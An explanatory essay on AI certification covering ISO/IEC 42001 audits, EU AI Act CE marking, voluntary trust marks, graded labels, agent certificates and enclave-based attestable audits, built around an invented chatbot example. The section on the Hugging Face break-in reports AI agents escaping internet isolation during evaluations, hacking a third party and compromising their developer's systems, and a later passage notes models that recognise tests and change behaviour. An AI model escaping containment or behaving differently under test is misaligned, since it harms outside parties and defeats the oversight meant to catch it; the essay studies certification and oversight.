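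Corrie would need a list of the AI systems it builds or buys, a named person responsible for Marlin, a written assessment of how Marlin could affect shoppers, and a procedure for handling incidents. It would also need records of its tests and of its checks on the company that supplies A-4.

Nothing on this list sets a maximum leak rate, and Corrie defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it decides that one leak in 100 attempts is tolerable, writes down its reasons and monitors the rate, an auditor may find the management system in order, even though Marlin would leak ten times as often as CS-7 allows.

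### How the audit works

The first audit has two stages, which Sigman (2025) describes from the auditor's side in *ISO 42001*. In Stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents. In Stage 2, they interview staff, observe work and collect evidence that people do what the documents describe.

Auditors examine only a sample of the evidence, so they can miss problems. Suppose Corrie made 40 changes to its AI systems last year and skipped the risk assessment for four of them. An auditor who picks eight changes at random has about a 39% chance of seeing only complete files. Auditors will almost certainly catch a company that skips most of its assessments, but they may miss one that skips a few.

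The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for surveillance visits about 12 and 24 months after Stage 2, and tests roughly a third of the system each time. In the third year, the certifier examines the whole scope again before renewing the certificate. A practice that lapses soon after Stage 2 can therefore go unnoticed for a year, or longer if the first visit concentrates on other parts.

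The scope statement on the certificate shows which services the management system covers and the company's role. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that organisations can scope their certification "as they see fit". Oracle, for example, has several certified management systems, including one for its cloud AI services and another for its health services. The roles come from a separate ISO vocabulary. In the definition quoted by the certifier Schellman, an AI producer "designs, develops, tests, and deploys" products or services that use AI.

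ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, so an outsider looking for one must start with the company or the certifier. Anthropic provides its certificate through an online Trust Center, and Microsoft offers the certificate and audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot on a similar portal. Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a guide for corporate buyers, recommends checks for the related security standard ISO 27001 that work equally well here. The buyer checks the accreditation, scope and expiry date, as a retailer would for Marlin, and confirms that the surveillance audits are up to date. The buyer can also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and those it has left out, with its reasons.

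### Rules for the certifiers

Two certifiers could audit Corrie against the same standard, and one could check far more thoroughly than the other. ISO (2025) released ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to set requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. It adds requirements on auditors' competence, the calculation of audit time and the contents of certification documents, according to AI Era's online guide *ISO/IEC 42001*. Audit time matters because an auditor with two days at Corrie will open fewer files than one with ten.

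The market started before these rules existed. The American accreditation body ANAB accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, Schellman, in October 2024 (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard*, 2024). BSI, the British standards company, was the first to get accreditation from UKAS. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) dates the announcement to November 2025, though CEPA gives the date as January 2026. Some of the best-known AI certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006, so a buyer who relies on one should ask whether the certifier has since adopted that standard.

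### Who holds a certificate

CEPA describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first global trust mark for AI and names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. The security firm Bright Defense found no verified global figure for the number of holders in its article *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026). The article reports that the consultancy BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations in the world with a certificate.

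According to the companies, most of these certificates cover particular products. IBM has one for its Granite language models, after an audit by Schellman. The certifier Mastermind issued Microsoft a certificate for Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives business customers access to AI models. The certificate AWS announced on 25 November 2024 covered four named services, including Amazon Bedrock. CEPA says only that Google's certification covers parts of its AI operations.

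Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. The company lists it in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers readers elsewhere for information about consumer products such as the free version of Claude. A consumer who sees "Anthropic is ISO 42001 certified" would have to open the certificate to learn whether it covers the version they use. OpenAI describes the widest scope of the six, covering both its consumer and business products.

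### For and against certifying the organisation

When Corrie replaced A-4 with A-5, Marlin's product certificate stopped describing the system that shoppers were using. A certificate for Corrie's management system would have stayed valid, and at the next visit the auditor could have asked whether Corrie assessed A-5 before switching to it. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit found the same difficulty in cybersecurity, where products are hard to certify because they change constantly. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) says that, in general, the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may expire. To deal with this problem, Cihon and colleagues recommend combining criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, with technical criteria that change with the technology. Their 2021 survey of AI certification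 found programmes for systems, individuals and organisations but none for the management of processes.

An organisational audit can also assess Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly Corrie tested Marlin, because an auditor can read the test records and question the engineers who made them. Some evidence from older standards suggests that certified companies work differently. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of the ISO 9000 series on quality management that found results like those for ISO 14001, though these are also correlations.

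The main objection to such a certificate is that it provides no direct evidence of what a model does. CEPA acknowledges that the certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT, prevent misuse of Claude or show that Gemini is free from bias. A company can follow every procedure and still release an unsafe model if nobody knows how to test for its faults. A small developer with excellent engineers and poor paperwork might fail the audit even though its product is safer.

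How much this matters depends on what the buyer is deciding. A retailer who wants to know whether Marlin is leaking addresses this month needs the results of a product test. A retailer about to sign a three-year contract, during which Corrie may change the underlying model several times, would benefit more from evidence about how Corrie handles changes.

### Two ways for a certificate to fail

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two failures. In the first, which they call symbol-substance decoupling, a company has the certificate without the practice behind it. Corrie's engineers might fill in their risk assessments after release, copying the text from the previous product. The research they review suggests assessing companies continuously and using qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Stage 2 provides for such assessors,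 but a yearly visit that covers a third of the system falls short of continuous assessment. A company may also follow a standard more fully in some teams than in others, so an auditor who samples Corrie's most diligent team will overestimate how well the whole company follows it.

In the second failure, means-ends decoupling, the company does everything the standard requires, but the standard doesn't achieve its purpose. Cihon and colleagues trace this to criteria based on a mistaken view of the problem's causes. They note that uniform rules may not suit local circumstances, and that a narrow rule may improve one thing and worsen another, as when a performance standard for AI increases energy use. Rigid rules may also keep a company from finding a better solution.

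ISO/IEC 42001 partly avoids rigidity by letting each company set its own risk criteria, which also lets Corrie set them too low. A stricter audit would help with the first failure but not this one, because it would only confirm more reliably that Corrie follows an inadequate procedure.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations and got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed its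 involvement and called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI and two outside research groups, one of them the evaluator METR, published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's certificate was probably in force at the time, but the public evidence is thin. EFROS (2026), a small website that tracks companies' credentials, found no ISO/IEC 42001 attestation for OpenAI as of May 2026. Another tracker, StackPosture (2026), recorded one on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June, a month before the break-in. If both are right, the certificate was only weeks into its three-year term when the break-in happened.

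Three OpenAI pages on security and compliance don't give an outsider enough information to carry out the checks that took minutes for Marlin. *Security & privacy*, a web page for customers, displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified". In the text beneath, OpenAI claims "certifications" for the security standard ISO 27001, but for ISO/IEC 42001 it says only that it maintains a management system. It names no certifier, issue date or expiry date. The front page of the *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards but not this one. *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, covers six audit programmes, three for business products and three for government ones, but not ISO/IEC 42001. These omissions don't show that a certifier had withdrawn the certificate.

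It is unclear whether the certificate covered the evaluations. OpenAI gives its scope as the company's "consumer and business AI products and models", in the roles of AI producer and AI provider. Read narrowly, that excludes a research model that no customer will ever use. A wider reading would include the model, because testing is part of what a producer does and OpenAI says it runs such evaluations to decide which safeguards its models need before deployment. The evaluations also involved agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as internal-only. The wording fits the narrow reading somewhat better, but only the full scope statement on the certificate could resolve the question.

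OpenAI had made further commitments outside the certificate in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published by 28 May. The framework describes OpenAI's approach to risk as "informed by" ISO 42001 and other standards. Its risk assessments apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where a model might circumvent oversight. It also includes a plan for detecting safety incidents, judging their severity and notifying the right teams. OpenAI had not promised in the framework to give models under internal evaluation the same safeguards as its products, and neither the framework nor the certificate was a claim that its models could not break out of a test.

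OpenAI's account of the causes describes something like both failures. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI had a plan for escalating warnings, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. That resembles having the symbol without the practice, although one lapse doesn't prove that the company failed the standard, which provides for things going wrong and requires a response. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

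The missing safeguards look more like the second failure. During these evaluations, OpenAI did not apply its product safeguards or run the monitors that read its models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company could weigh that risk, decide that internal tests need less protection, record the decision and still satisfy a standard that lets it set its own criteria.

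On the narrow reading of the scope, however, neither failure occurred. The certificate could have been accurate about OpenAI's products while the danger came from a research model it did not cover. Checking the certificate would not have made Hugging Face safer, because the break-in did not depend on Hugging Face buying anything from OpenAI. If the scope statement had specified whether it covered internal research and evaluation, outsiders could at least have seen whether that work was certified.

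## Marks and labels for AI products and agents

A retailer choosing between Marlin and a rival needs an assessment of the products themselves, which product marks offer and a certificate for Corrie's management system does not. Some AI systems will have to carry a legal marking in the European Union, and private certifiers sell voluntary seals. Researchers have also proposed graded labels and digital certificates that one AI agent could show to another.

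### CE marking under the EU's AI Act

A manufacturer puts the letters CE on a toy or a heart monitor to declare that the product meets the EU laws that apply to it. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends this marking to the systems it classes as high-risk. These systems fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics, hiring, education, essential services, policing and migration. The second covers AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, where a failure could injure someone. Marlin looks up orders and pays refunds, so it is in neither group and Corrie will not need a CE marking for it under the Act.

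The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider. The provider gets to the marking in these steps:

1. It builds the system to meet the Act's requirements, which concern risks, training data, logs, information for customers, supervision by people, accuracy and security.
2. It sets up a quality management system and writes technical documentation.
3. It assesses the system against the requirements, or has an outside body do so.
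4. It signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the marking, the last two steps in AgentCertified's *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a commercial guide.
5. It monitors the system in use and has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

A high-risk product that switched to a new underlying model, as Marlin did, might therefore need a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they are sold, if the provider planned and documented the changes at the first assessment.

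The third step determines how much independent checking supports the marking. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 43*, sets out the routes. A notified body is an outside body that a national authority has designated to do this checking.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
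| Biometrics, where such standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| Products under listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Providers who assess their own systems follow the Act's Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that it developed the system as documented, so the result is a declaration rather than a certification. A job applicant who sees the letters CE on a hiring tool learns that its maker has accepted legal responsibility for the claim that it meets the Act's requirements. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters, but few applicants will know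 to look for one.

A biased hiring tool can do serious harm, so under Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for suppliers' declarations, the case for self-assessment here depends on penalties and market surveillance. It also depends on how many competent assessors there are, because outside assessment is of little use if there are too few. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

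AI in regulated products gets more outside scrutiny because many of those products already need an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote this part of the Act. Product assessors must now also examine the product's AI and the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has followed official standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps this option only if it has also followed standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

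### Standards that are still arriving

These official standards are called harmonised standards. A provider who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which is when the presumption takes effect.

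By early December 2026, one standard had reached this stage, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the Act. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation works, so meeting it does not create a presumption that a given system is accurate or secure.

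Standards on those subjects are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was a draft open for comment in May. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is due to be published on 12 January 2027, according to its catalogue entry. The delay matters most for biometrics, where a provider may assess its own system only if standards cover the requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 does not cover them, so under the standards now available a face-recognition company would need a notified body to assess its system.

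To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft with a favourable result in public consultation could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional procedure, under which comments from the consultation wait for the next edition. A first edition may therefore be published with known faults, and providers who follow it will still get the presumption of conformity once the Commission accepts it. Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the committees reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission on 27 November.

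The European Union delayed CE marking under the Act because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Providers must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a CE mark on a smart appliance refers to other laws and does not show whether its AI meets the Act.

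Some systems will stay unmarked for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units without certification until it significantly changes the design. Developers therefore have a reason to release early, and a buyer in 2029 may find an unmarked older system beside a marked newer one.

### Voluntary marks in South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland

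Companies that don't want to wait for the law can apply for a private mark. Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, offers one called the AI Trust Mark, for AI systems and products that contain them. *Global AI trust certification* (Fernández Peñalver, 2025) lists its nine criteria. Seven follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems almost heading by heading, and the other two are quality management and monitoring after sale.

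Nemko first assigns the system one of three risk levels, R1 to R3, based on its intended use, complexity and possible effect on society. Assessors then interview staff, read documents and point out gaps for the company to fix. Once the system meets the minimum requirements, Nemko issues the mark and a report on strengths and areas for improvement. The initial scope does not include direct testing of the AI model. In Marlin's case, the assessors could check that Corrie had a procedure for measuring leaks and kept the results, but they would not make any of the 5,000 attempts themselves. Unlike the self-assessed CE marking, the mark involves an outside assessor, but that assessor looks mainly at the development process.

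The first holder was Samsung Electronics, for a service that uses AI to diagnose faults in home appliances and lets technicians fix some of them remotely. In March 2026 the service received both Nemko's mark and AI+, a South Korean certification from the Korean Standards Association (KSA), according to Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026). According to Nemko Digital's case study *AI Trust Mark*, Nemko set the risk level, KSA carried out the on-site interviews and document reviews, and Nemko issued the mark, which remains subject to periodic surveillance.

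According to the case study, Nemko also supported Samsung "throughout the full AI Trust Mark certification journey". A certifier that helps an applicant prepare has a stake in the result. KSA's part in the checks reduces this problem, but KSA was Nemko's commercial partner and was awarding its own certificate.

An appliance owner would struggle to tell what the marks cover. Nemko Digital's announcement presents the certification as confirmation that the service meets international standards for performance, reliability and transparency. But Nemko's mark did not originally involve testing the model, so any conclusion about performance would have to come from Samsung's own tests or from AI+. The announcement does not separate what each certificate assessed.

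Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022. A company uses it to run technical tests on its own system, answers questions about its processes, and gets a report that it can show to customers. The framework does not set an ethical standard that systems must meet, or guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias. If Corrie gave a retailer such a report, the retailer would learn more than it would from a seal, but it would have to judge the results itself and trust Corrie to have run the tests properly.

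Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They found that only one, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, gave consumers a recognised mark with documented value in procurement. None of the ten required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

### Proposals for graded labels

Two proposals for AI borrow from LEED, the rating system for green buildings. A building earns credit for energy, water, materials and other features, and its total determines which of four levels it gets, so it can do well overall without being perfect in any category.

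*SECure* (Gupta, Lanteigne and Kingsley, 2020) proposes such a certificate for the environmental and social impact of AI. It would reward models that need less computation and those trained by federated learning, which uses data on people's own devices without pooling it. It would also reward arrangements that let people control how others use their data and withdraw consent. These criteria overlap with safety mainly in the protection of personal data, so a system could earn an excellent rating and still give dangerous advice.

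The certificate's design is the more useful part for safety marks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that companies display their certification marks widely, but that the statement of what the assessor examined is hard to get, as is also the case with OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 badge. They propose printing the scope of the assessment on the certificate itself. Certificates would expire very soon after issue because AI systems change quickly. Frequent renewal is expensive, so Gupta and colleagues would automate as much of the assessment as possible and give applicants open-source tools to prepare for it. Several certifiers would compete, using one standard measurement so that buyers could compare their results.

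That measurement did not exist yet. Gupta and colleagues were still looking for a formula that would combine hardware and software into one score, and researchers disagreed even about how to measure energy use. Some calculated carbon emissions from the electricity a model used, while others preferred to count its arithmetic operations, which critics considered an unreliable guide to energy use. Two certifiers using different methods could rank the same two models in opposite orders.

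In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in which an independent body would certify deployed systems, including the safeguards and organisation around the model. The lowest tier would rest on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as red-team results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit, for example that a medical system had improved patients' access to care. The tiers are modelled on medicine's ranking of evidence, which runs from expert opinion up to randomised trials and systematic reviews. The certifier would raise the thresholds as methods improved.

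The paper sketches these tiers without setting thresholds for any of them. It also argues that current tests examine models instead of deployed systems, and that the most capable models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour. A lowest tier that relied on existing test results would have the same weaknesses, even if an independent body verified every document.

The higher tiers could also mislead buyers into reading "gold" as "safest". A gold system in this scheme has better evidence of doing good than a "bronze" one, but it is not necessarily less likely to do harm. The scheme would set a minimum standard for risk at every level.

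### A pass or a grade

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want tiers because they think a minimum standard tends to become a maximum. Once a company meets it, further work earns no recognition. Marlin's certificate shows how strong this effect can be. CS-7 allows at most 5 leaks in 5,000 attempts. Suppose Halden added a top grade for systems with at most one leak. If every attempt has the same chance of causing a leak, the results would be as follows.

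| Marlin's true leak rate | Chance of a pass (at most 5 leaks) | Chance of the top grade (at most 1 leak) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 62% | 4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 96% | 29% |
| 1 in 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

If the only available result is a pass, Corrie has a strong incentive to cut the leak rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. Cutting it further to 1 in 5,000 would prevent more than half of the remaining leaks but raise Corrie's chance of passing by only about four percentage points. The top grade gives Corrie a stronger incentive to make that further cut, which raises the chance of earning the grade from 29% to 74%.

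Grades also have thresholds, however, so they spread companies' effort over several points instead of concentrating it at one, as a pass mark does. A company whose system is just short of the top grade will work on the graded property, while one whose system is in the middle of a band has little to gain from a small improvement.

Luck also plays a larger part. Two identical systems that each leak once in 2,000 attempts could easily get different grades, and a retailer would think one was safer. Halden could make such errors rare by testing more. With 50,000 attempts and a limit of 10 leaks for the top grade, a system with this leak rate would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting it. But the test would take ten times as long, and the extra cost would be hardest on small developers.

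A grade that combines several properties can hide the one that matters. Suppose Marlin scores 95 for energy use, 95 for documentation, 90 for reliability and 40 for privacy. The average is a respectable 80, and Corrie could raise it by improving whichever score is cheapest to improve, which may not be privacy. A label that shows all four scores avoids this but takes more effort to read. The certifier could also require a minimum score for each property before combining them.

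Which form is better depends on who needs protection. A bank comparing suppliers can use grades, though the number of leaks is more useful. A shopper whose address Marlin leaks didn't choose the supplier, and a low grade doesn't help her if the retailer saw it and bought the system anyway. A compulsory minimum protects outsiders better because it keeps the worst products off the market. The two can be combined, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues intend their tiers to add to legal requirements.

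### Certificates that agents read

An AI agent could check a detailed certificate as quickly as a shopper notices a seal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed certificates attached to an agent that others can read before dealing with it. Browsers already check similar certificates for websites to confirm who controls an address, and they warn users if the connection is insecure.

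An agent certificate covers an instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own user, memory, tools and history. Two retailers may both run Marlin 3.1, but if only one has connected it to the company's email, the two copies can do very different things. An agent certificate could record that email access, whereas a product mark covers the version the certifier saw.

Chan and colleagues suggest several claims that a certificate might contain:

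- which tools the agent can use
- how capable it is, including any changes since its original training
- how far it may act without human approval
- how it treats sensitive information, for example whether it deletes personal data after use

The claims in a certificate could come from the agent's user, the company that runs the agent or an outside auditor. An identifier for the agent instance would hold the certificates, and a cryptographic scheme would stop others from copying the identifier. Anyone or any system reading a certificate has to verify that its claims are true and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. The infrastructure must also allow the issuer to revoke a certificate.

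Suppose a shopper asks a personal assistant agent to return a pair of shoes. Before sharing the shopper's address, the assistant reads the certificate of the retailer's agent, finds that the agent deletes addresses after use and needs human approval for large refunds, and goes ahead. If the certificate had expired, the assistant could have stopped and asked the shopper. If enough agents did this, developers would have a reason to build agents that qualify for certificates, which is the "race to the top" that Chan and colleagues hope for. It would also partly solve the problem of buyers who ignore certificates, though someone would still have to decide what the assistant should look for.

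Chan and colleagues are cautious about what such certificates could prove. An issuer can establish which tools an agent has by examining its configuration. But nobody can reliably guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, so certifying this would create a false sense of security. Measuring capabilities after users have modified an agent would probably require access to its activity logs, which may contain private information. Claims about future behaviour may also become less reliable the longer an agent runs, so when to revoke a certificate remains an open question.

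Unreliable issuers are another risk. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified the privacy practices of websites, but often did not carry out the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certification. The mark evidently failed Spence's condition. Agents would worsen the problem if they trusted such an issuer automatically and at high speed.

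Identifiers can also cause harm. Attackers could steal them or use leaked records of an agent's activity to choose valuable targets. An identifier is also useful only if many other parties recognise it, so the first developers to adopt one would benefit little. Sometimes testing a product directly is simpler. For example, an agent that buys software from another agent can run the program to see whether it works, instead of relying on the seller's certificate.

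### One model in two products

A-4 is a general-purpose model with customers besides Corrie. Suppose a second invented company, Denham, uses it in Sorrel, an agent that ranks job applicants. A-4 tends to mark people down for career gaps, which puts parents and carers at a disadvantage. This does no harm in Marlin, which doesn't rank anybody. The same model is therefore unsafe in Sorrel but, at least in this respect, safe in Marlin.

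The CE marking handles part of this well, because under the Act it depends on what a system is for. A-4 gets no CE marking of its own that Denham could reuse. Sorrel is a hiring tool, so from 2 December 2027 Denham must assess it, unless an identical version was already on sale. But Denham does this assessment itself. If its staff never compare applicants with and without career gaps, Sorrel gets the marking even though Marlin, which has none, is safer.

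For Nemko's mark, outside assessors would examine Denham's work. They would presumably assign Sorrel a higher risk level than Marlin, and they might ask why the records contain no test for career gaps. They would not submit any applications to Sorrel themselves, so they could miss the fault if Denham had run a poor test and documented it neatly.

A grade for A-4 alone would be the worst guide. A top privacy grade would be accurate but irrelevant to Sorrel, and an average over many properties would hide the tendency. Papakonstantinou and colleagues avoid these problems by grading each deployed system on its results. To reach a higher tier, Denham would have to show what happened to real applicants, and a good study would probably reveal the pattern. But the evidence would come from people Sorrel had already ranked unfairly, and the lowest tier would not require it.

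An agent certificate could prevent some misuse. For example, a job board's agent could refuse to send CVs to an agent whose certificate covers only customer service. Sorrel's certificate might truthfully state that Sorrel reads CVs and that a person approves every rejection. A claim that Sorrel ranks applicants fairly would be much harder to verify, and the job board's agent could not test it from a single exchange.

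In all four designs, Denham needs information about A-4 that only its maker may have. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by experts from universities, companies and non-profit groups, identified this as a general problem. According to the report, there was no agreed map of who is responsible for which layer of an AI system, so a certifier might not know whom to ask for proof of a claim.

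The Digital Omnibus fills some of the gap for high-risk systems. Denham and the maker of A-4 must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that Denham needs to comply. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot avoid this duty by releasing the model under an open-source licence. The rule is weaker if Denham buys a finished product and converts it. If Denham turned Marlin into a tool for screening applicants, Corrie would normally have to hand over documentation, disclose known faults and allow testing, unless it had clearly specified that Marlin must not be turned into a high-risk system.

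## Marks that a computer can check

The maker of A-4 could answer some of Denham's questions without handing over the model. It could run Denham's test on A-4 and supply a software-checkable record that this model got this result on this test. With an ordinary test report, Denham has to trust whoever ran the test, either the maker or Halden, to have described it accurately. Isolated hardware and cryptographic proofs can replace part of that trust.

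### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing even one of A-4's weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model) produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, or to recover the file from its hash. A digital signature shows who issued a message. Halden signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If Halden signs a message containing the hash of A-4, the hash of the CS-7 test and the score, the check will fail if someone later swaps in another model, test or score. But the check would still pass if Halden had signed a false score, and nobody can tell from the hash how A-4 behaves.

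### Running the test in isolated hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. It also hashes the software the enclave loads and signs this hash, called the measurement, with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement is a remote attestation. As Bicakci explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an outsider checks three things. The signature must lead back to the chip's manufacturer, and the measurement must match that of software the outsider already trusts. The attestation must also contain a random number the outsider has just supplied, which prevents the operator from replaying an old attestation.

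Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test. The protocol runs as follows:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates encryption keys and publishes an attestation that includes its public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then uploads the model, and the auditor the test code and data, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
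3. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither party's code can tamper with the rest of the system.
4. The enclave releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a record containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, and the record goes into a public log.
5. When a user later wants to use the model, a new enclave fetches the record from the log. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash differs from the one in the record.
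6. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

Steps 5 and 6 would have stopped Corrie's switch from A-4 to A-5. The two models have different hashes, so the enclave would not have run A-5 under A-4's result, whether or not Corrie told anyone. The check is also stricter than Halden's procedure. Halden can decide that a small correction doesn't affect the verdict, but any correction to the weights changes the hash, so every update needs a new test.

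The protocol covers models, so a record for Marlin would also need hashes of the parts that Corrie built around A-4. Bicakci's design, meant for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications, has a signed record that covers the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the application as well as the model. If Marlin used this design, the retailer's database would still be outside the enclave, and its contents change with every order.

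Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. Its enclaves could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models, so the team chose a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compressed it to four bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries), and ToxicChat (whether a model produces toxic replies). The speeds and costs below are per token, a word fragment that models read and write.

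| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. At the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this overhead comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubles the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in isolation could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

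These costs are small for a one-time test. If each of the 5,000 attempts in CS-7 used 100 tokens, a model of this size would need about 75 hours in the enclave and cost $29. The GPU would finish in about 41 minutes for 60 cents. A much larger model would be harder to test because its weights may not fit in one isolated machine.

A developer may want to test a compressed model but sell the full one. The protocol has an optional first step for this, in which an enclave compresses the full model and signs a record of both hashes. This record proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. Their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points. On 500 ToxicChat prompts, the compressed model gave 12 toxic replies and the full one 13, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to reveal a modest difference in rare behaviour.

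An attested result therefore proves that a model with this hash got this result on a test with that hash, in an enclave running known software. It doesn't prove that the test measures safety or that 2.4% is low enough. If the auditor keeps the test secret, the public must also trust the judgment of the auditor and any regulator who approved the test. Everyone must trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon, which also ran the machines. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation simply moves trust to the vendor's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack.

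Some companies already offer attestation with their answers, mainly to protect customers' privacy. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that clients can check the attestation before they send a prompt, and auditors can compare it with fingerprints of the public source code. OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service. Miller also describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on isolated hardware. An attestation identifies the code on the machine, but someone still has to read that code and look for leaks.

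### Proving a score without revealing the model

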